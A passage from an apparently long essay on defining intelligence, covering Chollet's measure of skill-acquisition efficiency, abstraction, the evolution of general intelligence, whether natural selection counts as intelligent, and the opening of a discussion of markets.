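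The other way is to supply enormous amounts of practice. A program could store every situation it has met along with a good response, then handle each new situation by finding the most similar stored one and giving the same response. This is a lookup table that tolerates small differences. With unlimited practice it could do well at any video game, because hardly any situation would be far from one it had stored.

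Chollet's example of skill gained from extensive training is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. It played a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. This shows that a program can have great skill but little flexibility, though one program can't show that everything trained on a lot of data is this brittle.

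Some AI researchers complain that whenever a machine masters a task that seemed to need intelligence, critics say that the task didn't need it after all. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses a process with its product. Writing a chess program took intelligence, but the intelligence belonged to the programmers. This is a good reply when people wrote the solution themselves, but its application is less clear when a program learned the solution from data. Chollet agrees that such a program may be intelligent, depending on how much data it needed and how far its skill extends beyond that data.

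### What counts as new

Generalisation is the ability to handle situations that differ from those met before. A situation can be new to a system but not to its developer, as when a noughts-and-crosses program looks up a position for the first time in a table that its developer drew up. Chollet calls handling situations that are new to the system "system-centric generalisation", and handling those that are new to both the system and its developer "developer-aware generalisation". He is mainly interested in the second, because it takes account of any knowledge that the developer has put in.

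For living things, natural selection takes the place of the developer. Chollet points out that people today deal with situations that no earlier human faced. The flatworms that regrew barium-tolerant heads also seem to have faced a problem that was new to both them and their ancestors, although it was only one problem.

Situations can also be more or less new, and Chollet distinguishes four levels of generalisation.

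| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that involve no uncertainty | A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possibility |
| Local, or robustness | New cases of a familiar task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs, after training on many labelled ones |
| Broad, or flexibility | Unforeseen situations across many related tasks | A robot that can walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee |
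| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | A person learning to play the piano or do algebra |

A sorting program belongs at the lowest level, even though it can sort lists that nobody has ever seen, because its developer can prove in advance that it will work on every list. No list is therefore new in the relevant sense. The boundaries between the other levels depend on how finely we divide domains. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, could count as a new case of a familiar task or as a new task. This ambiguity is one reason to want a measure that doesn't rely on the levels.

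### The formula

Chollet starts from the shortest program, *S*, that reaches a chosen level of skill at a task. Its length in bits is H(*S*), which is Kolmogorov complexity again, written with a different letter. He also uses H(*S* | *x*), the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when given *x*. This length is close to zero if *x* contains everything in *S*, and about H(*S*) if *x* is irrelevant.

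The priors term, P, is the share of *S* that the system has built in at the start. If *A* is the system before any training,

P = (H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)) / H(*S*).

Only relevant knowledge counts, so a chess program doesn't lose much by having an encyclopedia in its memory.

The experience term, E, is the amount of new and relevant information that the system receives in training, again divided by H(*S*). For each step, Chollet counts how much closer to *S* a perfect learner could have got by using that step's data, starting from what the system knows at that point. He then adds up the steps. Repeated information adds nothing to E once the system has learned it, but it counts each time until then, so E can be greater than 1 for a slow learner.

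Generalisation difficulty, GD, reflects how far the test differs from the training. Let *R* be the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. Then

GD = H(*S* | *R*, *A*) / H(*S*).

Chollet's text describes this as the share of the solution that *R* and *A* explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained. The formula fits better with the rest of his account, in which a task has no generalisation difficulty if the simplest program that succeeds in training also passes the test.

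Chollet gives the example of a program that learns to label numbers as true or false. In training it sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fit these examples is that positive numbers are true. In the test, −0.1 is true, so the rule fails. A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right, although it is longer. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes a longer program than fitting the training examples does. The example doesn't show that longer rules are generally better, since the short rule would have been right if −0.1 had been false.

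For a single task, the system's score is GD/(P + E), multiplied by the skill reached and by a weight for how much we value that skill. Training can go in different ways, so Chollet takes the expected score over all the sequences of training that bring the system up to the required skill. A system that reaches it only half the time therefore loses half its score. Finally, he averages over the scope, which is the set of tasks we have chosen to consider:

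intelligence = average over the scope of [value × skill × expected GD/(P + E)].

Suppose two programs learn a board game, and the shortest program that plays it well enough is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 of these bits built in, so P is 0.2. Adding *R* still leaves 500 bits missing, so GD is 0.5. Each practice game provides 8 bits of useful new information. The quick learner absorbs all of it and needs 100 games to collect the 800 bits that weren't built in, so its E is 0.8. The slow learner absorbs only a tenth of it and needs 1,000 games, so its E is about 8. A third program has the whole solution built in.

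| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Ready-made player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice games | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Priors, P | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience, E | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty, GD | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| GD/(P + E) | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 |

All three end up playing equally well, but on this measure the quick learner scores about eight times as high as the slow one, and the ready-made player scores zero. Unless it makes some lucky guesses, a learner must get all 1,000 bits of its final program from its priors or its experience, so P + E can't be less than 1. The quick learner is therefore about as efficient as a learner with its priors can be.

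### How abstraction shrinks a search

The formula gives higher scores to systems that learn from little information, but it doesn't explain how they can do so. The usual explanation is that abstraction rules out many possibilities at once, so the system has fewer left to eliminate through experience.

A hypothetical machine reads cards. Each card has four squares in a row, each black or white, so there are 16 different cards. The machine rings a bell for some cards, and you have to work out the rule. Since each of the 16 cards may or may not ring the bell, there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible rules.

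You try three cards. The machine is silent when only the first square is black and when only the first two are. It rings when the first, second and fourth are black. These results eliminate seven-eighths of the rules and leave 8,192. But for any card you haven't tried, the bell would ring under exactly half of the remaining rules, so you have learned nothing about the other 13 cards. If you go on like this, you will have to try them all.

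Now suppose you guess that only the number of black squares matters. There are five possible numbers, from none to four, so only 2^5, or 32, rules are possible before you try any cards. The same three cards reduce these to four, and all four give the same result for 11 of the cards you haven't tried. If you also guess that the bell rings whenever there are at least a certain number of black squares, you start with six rules, and the three cards leave only the rule that the bell rings for three or more.

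| What you assume | Rules at the start | Rules after three cards | Untried cards you can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65,536 | 8,192 | 0 of 13 |
| Only the number of black squares matters | 32 | 4 | 11 of 13 |
| The bell rings at or above some number | 6 | 1 | 13 of 13 |

Counting the black squares is an abstraction, because it keeps what many cards have in common and ignores where the squares are. It also allows transfer, since counting would still be worth trying on a new machine that reads cards with twenty squares, even though a list of the old machine's results would be useless. There are more than a million such cards, but only 21 possible numbers of black squares.

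Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, call the rapid multiplication of possibilities "combinatorial explosion" and regard it as one of the greatest problems any natural mind faces. Because the laws of logic and probability apply to every subject, they contain no information about any particular one, so a mind equipped only with them would have too many possibilities to consider. Babies avoid this by starting with assumptions. At two and a half months, they are surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another. Without the assumption that solid objects can't do this, a baby would have to consider whether a toy train could run through a block of wood.

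Such assumptions save effort only if they are true. The three cards also fit the rule that the bell rings when the last square is black. If that is the real rule, someone who counts black squares will confidently make wrong predictions, and will never find the rule by considering only numbers. The no-free-lunch theorems imply more generally that no way of learning is good for every possible world. We admire good guessers partly because they sense which abstractions are likely to fit and readily drop one when it fails.

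### Where the measure depends on judgement

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, because all three of its terms depend on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's weights do. He suggests using a computable approximation. An approximation may be good enough for building better machines, but two approximations could rank the same systems differently.

Chollet admits that fully quantifying priors would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience to reach the same skill. To compare machines with people, we would need to know what priors people start with. Chollet relies on a theory from developmental psychology that human babies have basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. He designed his own test, a set of coloured-grid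 puzzles called ARC, to require no other knowledge.

It is also unclear which priors should count against a system. Chollet separates knowledge of the world, which a fair comparison has to allow for, from built-in ways of learning, which he says are the intelligence we are trying to measure. But the P in his formula covers everything in the initial system that helps to specify the solution, including the system's ways of learning. A learning method that contains a good assumption about a task would therefore lower the score. He accepts that the boundary between the two kinds of prior is fluid, but a good learner is likely to depend on priors that fall between the two, such as the expectation that causes come before their effects.

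The scope of tasks used to measure intelligence is also a choice. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when looking for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going next to the farthest point. People would score poorly if the scope contained only longest-route puzzles. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but no amount of fitness would help on Venus. He concludes that no absolute scale of intelligence exists, and that we should measure machines on the tasks that matter to people.

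This makes the measure openly human-centred, which Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid. That seems a reasonable trade-off if the aim is to build machines that are useful to us. But the measure is a poor way to settle whether a flatworm or a market is intelligent, because the answer would depend heavily on whether we included anything they do.

Using little information is also only one way to learn efficiently. An animal that learns to avoid a poisonous berry after one nearly fatal mouthful has used very little data but taken a great risk. Chollet says a definition could also account for computation, time, energy and risk. He leaves them out because he thinks efficiency with information is the most useful target for AI research, and that it often goes along with saving energy and avoiding danger.

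### How selection could produce a capacity for novelty

Cosmides and Tooby distinguished dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems that a species has long faced, from improvisational intelligence, which also uses conditions that are new or temporary. They then raised the problem of how intelligence could have evolved if it is the ability to deal with what is new.

Colour vision is dedicated to the natural light in which it evolved. A banana looks yellow at both noon and sunset, although it reflects far more red light than yellow at sunset, because our visual system corrects for natural changes in daylight. Under the sodium lamps in some car parks, red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown. Our ancestors never lived with that kind of light, so we did not evolve to correct for it.

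Cosmides and Tooby illustrate improvisation with a !Kung hunter who tips his arrows with poison from the larvae of one local beetle species. Most people have never seen this beetle, and many don't hunt at all, so humans can't have evolved an adaptation specifically for using its poison. The hunter can still use it by treating local facts as examples of more general categories, such as living things, projectiles and prey.

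It is hard to explain how natural selection could produce an ability to handle new situations. Selection builds a complex ability only when the conditions that make it useful last for many generations and hold across much of the species' range, which a new situation, by definition, hasn't done. There is also a computational difficulty, because specialised mechanisms are powerful but narrow, while general ones face combinatorial explosion. Cosmides and Tooby say that evolved minds therefore seem limited to "general ineptitude or narrow competences", yet people are competent in a wide range of situations.

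The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that general intelligence evolved specifically to deal with new problems. His examples were a fire that lightning starts near a camp, a drought that destroys the usual sources of food, and a flood that cuts someone off from their group. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, objects that this is contradictory, because problems that happened often enough for selection to act on them were not really new. Different instances of the same problem also have a lot in common. Lightning may start each fire in a different place, but fires spread, destroy what they reach, and go out when covered with earth or water.

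Koenigshofer answers that every situation combines new details with old relations. Among these relations he picks out causality, similarity, and covariation (the tendency of some events to occur together). The details differ from one generation to the next, so selection can't adapt animals to them. But causes have always had effects, so selection could favour animals that expected causes and effects and looked for them. General intelligence would then be a set of adaptations to very abstract and very old features of the world. It helps with new problems as hands help with typing, although hands evolved for grasping.

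Indigo buntings, which navigate by the stars, are a simpler case of the same arrangement. The night sky always appears to turn around a fixed point, and the birds are born with a tendency to use this. The star nearest to that point changes over the centuries, too fast for natural selection to keep up, so each bird has to learn which star it is.

This answers the evolutionary half of the puzzle well, because selection can act on what new situations have in common, even if the situations themselves don't recur. Koenigshofer also cites research by Kaufman and colleagues, who found that people with higher general intelligence reason better even about problems that would have been familiar to our ancestors. This finding counts against Kanazawa, who predicted an advantage only for new problems, but it doesn't show that selection built in causality, similarity and covariation.

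Koenigshofer claims that the three relations eliminate combinatorial explosion, but they seem too general to do this by themselves. In the card puzzle, knowing that something about the squares causes the bell to ring rules out almost none of the 65,536 rules. Knowing that similar cards have similar results doesn't help until you know what makes cards similar, which could be having the same number of black squares or having matching last squares. More specific expectations, such as that causes usually come shortly before their effects, would rule out more.

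Cosmides and Tooby look for the missing constraints in specialised abilities. They suggest that improvisational intelligence might come from bundling many dedicated intelligences together and adding a system that tracks where and when each temporary piece of information applies. Their answer is compatible with Koenigshofer's, which he presents as a different kind of bundle. But relations like causality are useful to every animal, so his account doesn't explain why people improvise so much more than other species. Cosmides and Tooby try to explain this difference by the disadvantages of becoming more general, which they think only our lineage has overcome.

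If either answer is right, nobody copes with anything completely new. Selection prepared the hunter to deal with living things and their effects in general, but he had to find out about the poisonous beetle himself. The definition must therefore refer to situations that are new in their details but share some structure with older ones, which is how Chollet describes extreme generalisation.

### Whether this is still optimisation

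Chollet's formula looks like a version of Yudkowsky's proposal to divide optimisation power by the resources used, with information as the resource. Yudkowsky's proposal left open how to count past design work. Chollet's formula fixes this by counting relevant design work as priors, so the lookup table for noughts and crosses scores close to zero. Chollet also says that researchers can treat creating an intelligent system as an optimisation problem in which they maximise an approximation of his formula.

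A defender of the optimisation view can say that abstraction and transfer amount to efficient optimisation when information is scarce. I see no way to refute this, because we can describe learning a task from few examples as reaching a high-ranking outcome with few resources. But two systems can have the same optimisation power and differ greatly in how much they had to be given to get it. Deep Blue optimised extremely well within chess, but it would have scored almost nothing on a measure of skill acquisition because it acquired no new skill by playing.

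The measure is less closely tied to abstraction than it appears. A computer could try to solve the card puzzle by checking possible rules against the three cards one by one, starting with the simplest to describe. It would soon find "three or more black squares" or "the last square is black", having seen no more cards than the person who thought of counting. If the two started with similar priors, they would get similar scores, even though the computer found its abstraction by exhaustive search.

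To give the person more credit, we would have to include the amount of computation used, which Chollet treats as optional. The computation needed to find a rule doubles with each extra bit in the rule's description, as in Hutter's computable version of AIXI. If the rule took 100 bits to describe, a system with ordinary resources could not try every candidate. It would need to describe the problem in terms that make the right rule short, as the person did by counting the black squares.

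## Whether evolution by natural selection is intelligent

Evolution is the hardest case for these definitions, because it has produced eyes, wings and brains without any of the reasoning that people would need to design them. It easily passes several of the tests. Natural selection counts as an optimisation process, and we can predict some of its results from its apparent goal. Anyone who knows about swimming would expect a fast hunter in open water to become streamlined, even though nobody could have listed in advance the mutations that turned a land mammal into a dolphin. Tuna and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs also became streamlined, from very different ancestors, which looks like reaching the same goal by different routes.

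Requiring intelligence to be broad doesn't exclude evolution either. Yudkowsky accepts that evolution works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. Selection can act on anything that starts with genes and ends by affecting reproduction, whatever kinds of cause and effect are in between.

Evolution would probably have some intelligence by Legg and Hutter's measure too, if we treated a population as the agent and its surviving offspring as the reward. A population that responds to selection does better in most stable environments than one that changes at random. It would do badly wherever the best response changed every few generations, because selection is too slow to keep up with such changes.

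### The weasel program

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a small program in the 1980s to show how far selection differs from chance. It starts with a random string of 28 characters, each a capital letter or a space. It makes many copies of the string with occasional errors, compares each copy with a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", and keeps the closest. It then repeats the process with that copy.

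With 27 symbols and 28 places, there are 27^28, or about 1.2 × 10^40, possible strings. A monkey typing at random would need about that many attempts on average. Dawkins's program found the line in 43 generations on its first run, and in 64 and 41 on the next two. If each generation had 100 copies, a typical run took about 5,000 trials. The search-efficiency measure K, which counts how many powers of ten a search saves compared with chance, is then

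K = log₁₀(1.2 × 10^40 / 5 × 10^3) ≈ 36.

This is much higher than the flatworm's 21, although the program fits on a single page. An even simpler method changes one character at a time and keeps each change that improves the match. It needs at most 26 attempts for each of the 28 places, or 728 in all, which raises K to about 37.

Both methods score so well because the comparison rewards partial success, like the clicks that help the thief with the bicycle lock. If the comparison showed only whether the whole line was right, the program would do no better than the monkey. The weasel program proves, as Dawkins intended, that keeping small improvements is vastly better than starting afresh each time, but it doesn't prove that natural selection is clever.

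Dawkins himself warned that the program is misleading in one respect, because it has a fixed target and evolution doesn't. A string with ten correct letters is still gibberish, and it survives only because it resembles the target. In the evolution of an eye, each stage has to be useful when it appears, as a patch of light-sensitive skin is useful for noticing a shadow.

The program also makes the search too smooth. A correct letter always helps, whatever the other letters are, but whether a change to one part of an animal helps can depend on its other parts. In our eyes, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which gives each eye a blind spot. An octopus's fibres run behind the light-sensitive cells, so it has no blind spot. We would see slightly better with the octopus's arrangement, but there seems to be no way to get there by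 small steps that each improve the eye.

Evolution is worst at finding routes that need a detour, like the one James's frog takes when it swims down, away from the air, to get round the rim of the jar. Selection favours whatever reproduces best now, so it doesn't take a population through a worse stage to reach a better one. Chance sometimes does, especially in small populations, but then the population is like the robot vacuum cleaner that gets out of a corner by reversing at random.

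### Why evolution is so inefficient

Yudkowsky's case against evolution rests on the cost of its trials, which use up millions of actual organisms.

Even helpful mutations usually fail to spread. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. Usually the first few carriers die young or don't pass it on. The same mutation therefore has to arise about fifty times, on average, before it becomes established. It then takes more than 2,000 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. A breeder who understood what the mutation did could spread it in a few generations.

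Selection also leaves most of the information from its trials unused. In the weasel program, every copy gets a score from 0 to 28, but the program uses the scores only to choose one copy out of 100, which takes less than 7 bits. It then discards the other copies and the scores. A person who kept them could soon work out which letters belonged where. Natural selection similarly keeps no record of failed designs, so the same harmful mutations keep coming back.

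Yudkowsky quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can do in an hour what evolution couldn't do in a billion years. He says the student is faster because the student "abstracts over the search space", not because of quadrillions of imagined experiments. For example, someone who realises that a poison works by blocking one enzyme can ignore every gene unrelated to that enzyme.

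Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, but here he explains the student's efficiency by abstraction. If this explanation is right, efficiency looks like a result of intelligence and abstraction like its cause, which is much closer to Chollet's view.

Yudkowsky also calls evolution the limiting case of design "with intelligence equal to zero", but this doesn't follow from his argument. If we divide optimisation power by the resources used, any process that achieves something scores above zero, however wasteful it is. If we measure against blind search instead, evolution scores far above zero. Yudkowsky could fairly say that evolution's score is too low to be worth calling intelligence, but that would require a threshold, which his definition doesn't set.

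### Trial in the world and trial in a model

Evolution may fall short of intelligence because it cannot test a design without building it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted creatures by how they test their options, and foxes living beside a frozen lake can illustrate his types.

- A Darwinian creature has fixed behaviour. Foxes that are born bold enough to walk on thin ice drown, and after many generations most foxes keep off it.
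- A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries things and repeats what works. A single fox falls through at the edge, gets out, and never goes back.
- A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, tries things in its head. The fox sees a branch fall through the ice, imagines itself doing the same, and stays dry.

A Popperian creature tests possible actions in its head before trying them, which, in Popper's phrase, lets its hypotheses die in its stead. Natural selection has no way to test variations in advance, so an organism bears the consequences of every trial.

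Whether trials take place in the world or in a model is important, but it doesn't determine whether something is intelligent. Skinnerian creatures carry out their trials in the world, and most people would call a rat that learns a maze this way fairly intelligent. A chemist also runs trials in the world when she tests a hundred compounds because no theory predicts which will work. Deep Blue tested its moves in a model, but it was no use outside chess.

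The AI researcher Abram Demski distinguishes between selection and control. A selection process can try many options, score each one and choose the best, as a route-planning program does with a map. A controller gets only one run through the world and has to act well as it goes, like a driver without a map. Evolution is partly like each. It compares many variants, but each variant is a real organism that changes its surroundings, and extinction can't be undone.

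These comparisons suggest that we should ask how a process chooses its next trial, as well as where the trial takes place. The chemist chooses her hundred compounds sensibly because she has learned what sort of compound tends to work. Whether evolution has anything comparable is a question about biology. It would not if mutations simply produced random changes to bodies, but several researchers now think that they don't.

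### How a lineage could learn

Mutations are random changes to genes, not to bodies. Genes shape the body through development, in which they switch each other on and off as an embryo grows. The effect of a mutation therefore depends on how the genes are connected, and those connections also evolve.

*Intelligent design without a creator?* (Watson, 2017) gives the example of an animal's legs. If the lengths of the front and hind legs vary independently, a taller animal needs several mutations, and the intermediate stages may be worse off because their front and hind legs are unequal. If a genetic connection makes the lengths of all four legs vary together, one mutation can make the animal taller. The mutation is just as random, but much more likely to be useful.

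Selection could produce such connections without foresight. If conditions that favoured longer front legs have always favoured longer hind legs too, a mutation that links the two helps immediately, because a change in one pair brings a matching change in the other. But if longer front legs are favoured sometimes with a longer tail and sometimes with a shorter one, a link between legs and tail would help in one period and do harm in the next, so it wouldn't last. Over many changes of conditions, the links that remain come to reflect which traits have regularly been favoured together.

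Neural networks can learn in much the same way, by strengthening the connections between units that are active together when the network succeeds. *How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) argues that the link between evolution and learning is formal, and that it might explain how evolution produces designs that look intelligent. *Evolutionary Connectionism* adds that a brain's cleverness comes from how its neurons are organised, not from the neurons being clever themselves. This is a good reply to the objection that evolution can't be intelligent because mutation and selection are each so simple.

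On this view, the learner is the lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants. What it learns counts as abstraction only if its development is prepared for new conditions as well as those its ancestors met.

### An experiment on generalisation

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated the evolution of insect-like bodies. Each body has four parts, such as antennae, forewings, hindwings and a tail, and four traits control each part. A network of interacting genes turns an initial pattern of gene activity into the adult body. An organism's fitness depends on how closely its body matches a target, which changes from time to time.

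The family had eight targets, all made by combining the same parts in different ways. The researchers selected for only three of them. They then fixed the connections between genes, started development from 5,000 random patterns of gene activity, and looked at which bodies appeared. They applied no selection at this stage, so any preference for particular bodies came from the evolved connections.

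| Conditions during evolution | Bodies that development then tended to produce |
|---|---|
| Target changes every 2 generations | One compromise that matched none of the three targets |
| Target changes every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Target changes every 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three bodies never selected for |
| Every 20,000 generations, with random noise in the targets | New bodies somewhat more often than without noise |
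| Every 20,000 generations, with a fitness cost for strong connections | About the same as with noise |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a fitness cost that favours fewer connections | All eight bodies |

The three targets shared some coincidences as well as real regularities. If the bodies with a tail all happen to have forewings too, selection will tend to link the two, making it hard for the organism to produce one without the other. Without noise or a penalty, the networks at first became better at producing all eight bodies. Later they kept improving at the old ones but became worse at the new ones. People who train neural networks call this over-fitting.

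Penalising connections removes many of the accidental links, because they bring less benefit than the real ones. The links within each part survived and those between parts disappeared, so development could combine the parts freely. This is like noticing that only the number of black squares matters in the card puzzle. In both examples, ignoring irrelevant connections lets a few examples cover many new cases.

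The new tendencies also helped the organisms adapt. When Kouvaris and colleagues fixed the connections and let the initial gene activity evolve towards each of the eight targets, the organisms with sparse networks adapted significantly faster than the others.

The simulation shows that selection for immediate fitness can produce a system that generalises. Every mutation survived or disappeared according to its effect in the current environment, and there were no competing lineages, so selection could not favour more adaptable lineages. But the researchers chose a family of targets whose parts were independent, and a preference for few connections suits such targets particularly well. When they penalised connections too heavily, the networks learned nothing useful. The environments were new only as combinations of familiar parts, so this is far from evolving a new structure such as a wing.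 On Chollet's levels, the result would probably count as local generalisation, or at most modest broad generalisation.

According to the University of Southampton's *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016), such results mean that evolution could anticipate what future environments will require, the way learning systems do. That is true if "anticipate" means relying on regularities that still hold. The simulated insects were ready for a new combination of wings and tail because the future resembled the past, but they would have been no better prepared than any other insect for something unprecedented.

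### Large networks and living things

A more recent argument leads to a different prediction about which living things should generalise well. In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) argues that natural selection becomes more likely to find a general solution as the network of interactions that controls an organism becomes larger. His example of a general solution is a nervous system that recognises snakes in general, rather than the exact outline of a rattlesnake.

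The argument comes from a surprising discovery about machine learning. As a system gets more adjustable connections, its errors on new cases first decrease and then increase, peaking when it has just enough connections to fit its training data exactly. With many more connections, the errors decrease again. A very large system can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find the simpler ones, partly because they take up more of the space of possible settings.

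Frank therefore expects yeast to generalise better than bacteria, and animals and plants to generalise better than yeast. He also expects old genetic circuits to generalise better than recent ones. He offers no new data for these predictions, but biologists could test them.

They also show how much conclusions about evolution depend on which result we borrow from machine learning. In the insect simulation, a penalty on connections produced full generalisation. Frank thinks that biology tends not to penalise complexity strongly, and that more connections may help. Both could be right, because a penalty could help a small network and be unnecessary in a very large one. But most of the evidence about large networks comes from training that works out which small change to each connection would reduce the error. Mutation makes changes at random, so even if evolution is a learning process, it might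 not find the simple solutions as reliably.

### The limits of learning from survival

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had earlier asked what a process like natural selection could learn. He treats an organism as something that responds to conditions, for example by making an enzyme when certain chemicals are present, and assumes that each combination of conditions has an ideal response. Mutation supplies a limited number of variants, and selection keeps those that do better on average. Valiant calls a kind of response evolvable if this process can get as close to the ideal as we like without an enormous population or number of generations.

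Everything evolvable in this sense is also learnable, but the reverse isn't true. A learner can use its errors on individual cases, while selection depends only on an organism's overall success.

Suppose there are 20 chemicals, and a cell should make an enzyme whenever an odd number of a particular seven are present. About a million groups of chemicals could be the relevant one. If every combination of chemicals is equally common, a cell that responds to the wrong group is right exactly half the time, even if its group includes six of the correct seven. Selection therefore can't favour cells whose groups are closer to the correct one. A learner who saw the right answer in each case could treat the cases as equations and find the group after about two dozen of them.

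Cells probably never face such a contrived problem, but the example shows that natural selection can be a real but weak form of learning. It also explains part of the student's advantage without relying on consciousness or planning, since the student can find out why an experiment failed while a lineage gets only the result.

### Calling evolution intelligent outright

Some authors say that evolution, or something that evolves, is intelligent. Schull (1990), in *Are species intelligent?*, proposed that species process information in such a complex and adaptive way that it may be useful to regard them as intelligent. To compare evolving species with intelligent animals, he used the adaptive landscape, a picture in which height stands for fitness and a population climbs towards the nearest peak.

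A population can get stuck with a poor design, as happened with the vertebrate eye, if every small change would make it worse. Schull thought that species had several ways to do better, including selection between local populations. One small population might drift by chance through worse designs, evolve a better one, and then spread at the expense of the others. If this happened often, species would find good designs more reliably than simple hill-climbing suggests, but biologists have long disagreed about how often it does.

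Schull presented his idea as a fruitful way to think, which is easier to defend than a claim that species literally have minds. He subtitled his reply to critics "Not a Yes or No Question", which seems the right attitude.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) claim in *Open Ended Intelligence* that evolution deserves the name of general intelligence "more than anything else". They argue that intelligence begins in the process that forms agents and their problems, whereas definitions like Legg and Hutter's start with an agent that already has goals. For example, no insect had the problem of finding nectar before there were flowers. Flowers and their pollinators evolved together, and the problems they now solve arose in that process.

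Weinbaum and Veitas are right that an agent with a fixed goal leaves something out, and we do admire people who see a problem nobody else has noticed. But noticing a problem is different from creating one. A landslide creates problems for the animals in its way, and we don't admire it for that. Weinbaum and Veitas accept much of this, since they allow that galaxies, rivers and weather systems have an intelligence of their own, though usually a limited one. We therefore can't use their definition to answer our question, which is what evolution has that a river lacks.

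Some objections to calling evolution intelligent may be prejudice. *The Anthropocentrism of Intelligence* (Arjonilla and Kobayashi, 2019) blames human-centred assumptions for the lack of a theory that covers everything that behaves intelligently, not only people and machines. Evolution's lack of a brain and its slowness are not good reasons to exclude it. Including it still requires good reasons, though, and the best so far come from the work on learning.

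### Separating the process from what it produces

Producing humans does not make evolution intelligent, just as Deep Blue's programmers do not get credit for the chess it plays. When an engineer designs a bridge, the intelligence belongs to the engineer, not to evolution. People also pursue goals of their own, which often conflict with leaving more descendants, as when they use contraception.

Development is a harder case because it is both a product of evolution and part of how evolution works. Past selection shaped the connections between genes, and those connections now influence which new bodies appear for selection to act on. Similarly, experience changes the connections in a brain, which then produce its next guesses. We still credit a person with an idea when an earlier experience produced the brain state that led to it.

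A reasonable rule is to credit an evolving lineage with whatever affects how it produces and sorts new variants. This includes the genetic link between an animal's legs but not the engineer's knowledge of bridges. A wheat breeder's knowledge does affect which variants survive, but that selection isn't natural, so the credit goes to the breeder.

This rule also separates natural selection from the lineage it acts on. Natural selection is a constant tendency for whatever reproduces best to become more common. Like the mechanism that strengthens a rewarded connection in a brain, it doesn't learn. The lineage changes as a result of selection, so only the lineage could be intelligent.

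Natural selection may not be responsible for everything a lineage learns. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) argues that some biological networks can adapt, and even learn and generalise, without it. On this account, selection might sometimes only preserve adaptations that arose in another way. The idea needs more evidence from living things, but if it is right, the questions of whether evolution is intelligent and whether natural selection is intelligent could have different answers.

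Wang excludes evolution because its changes ignore experience and don't happen within one system's lifetime. Both reasons are weaker if we regard a species as a single long-lived system, as Schull did. If past regularities have shaped how its members develop, its new variants do depend on experience. The mutations themselves still don't, so Wang could keep his restriction, but he would have to explain why the randomness of the mutations matters more than the pattern in the variants they produce.

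### How much abstraction and transfer evolution shows

Transfer, in which something that succeeded in one kind of situation succeeds in another, is easy to find in evolution if we look only at results. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm, or helped them attract mates, before any dinosaur flew. A person who uses a coat as a sail has usually noticed that both have to stop the wind, but nothing in the dinosaur lineage needed to represent what warmth and flight have in common. Feathers happened to be light and broad, and selection then improved them for flying.

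The simulated insects come closer to abstraction, because their networks captured what the three targets had in common and left out the coincidences. This happened inside the system and produced bodies that no earlier environment had favoured. If we would call this abstraction in an artificial neural network, we can't consistently deny that it is abstraction here just because the network is made of genes.

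Requiring abstraction and transfer therefore doesn't exclude evolution, but it does change what most of evolution's achievements show. The weasel program had a K of 36 without abstracting anything, and a lineage can likewise become highly adapted by keeping small improvements, given enough time and deaths. The eye is evidence of a great deal of optimisation, but on its own it is poor evidence of intelligence. Better evidence would be a lineage that, in a new environment, produced useful variants more often than its past adaptations to particular environments could explain.

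The simulations make it likely that this sometimes happens, but not that it happens often. The flatworms that coped with barium may be an example. An evolving lineage can arguably have a small amount of intelligence. It has more when its development has captured lasting regularities, and none when it only accumulates lucky changes. Even at its best, it learns only from survival, over thousands of generations, and mostly recombines parts it already has.

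## Whether markets are intelligent

Markets are the other standard counterexample to definitions of intelligence as optimisation. Unlike evolution, a market consists of people who think about what they buy and sell, so a clever result may reflect their intelligence rather than the market's.

Bankruptcy removes companies much as death removes animals, but markets differ from evolution in how success spreads. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that companies differ from one another and go out of business, but can't copy themselves. A new company set up by a successful one may lack whatever made its parent successful, so good ways of running a company don't spread as reliably as helpful genes do. Markets must get many of their results in some other way, and the best-known explanation is that prices spread information.

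### How news about tin spreads

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek gives the example of tin becoming scarcer. Suppose a large mine floods. Its customers try to buy from other mines, and the price goes up. A cannery a thousand miles away now has to pay more for its tins. The manager has never heard of the flood, and she would act the same way if the cause were a new use for tin in electronics. She only needs to know how much harder tin has become to get, compared with the other things she could use.

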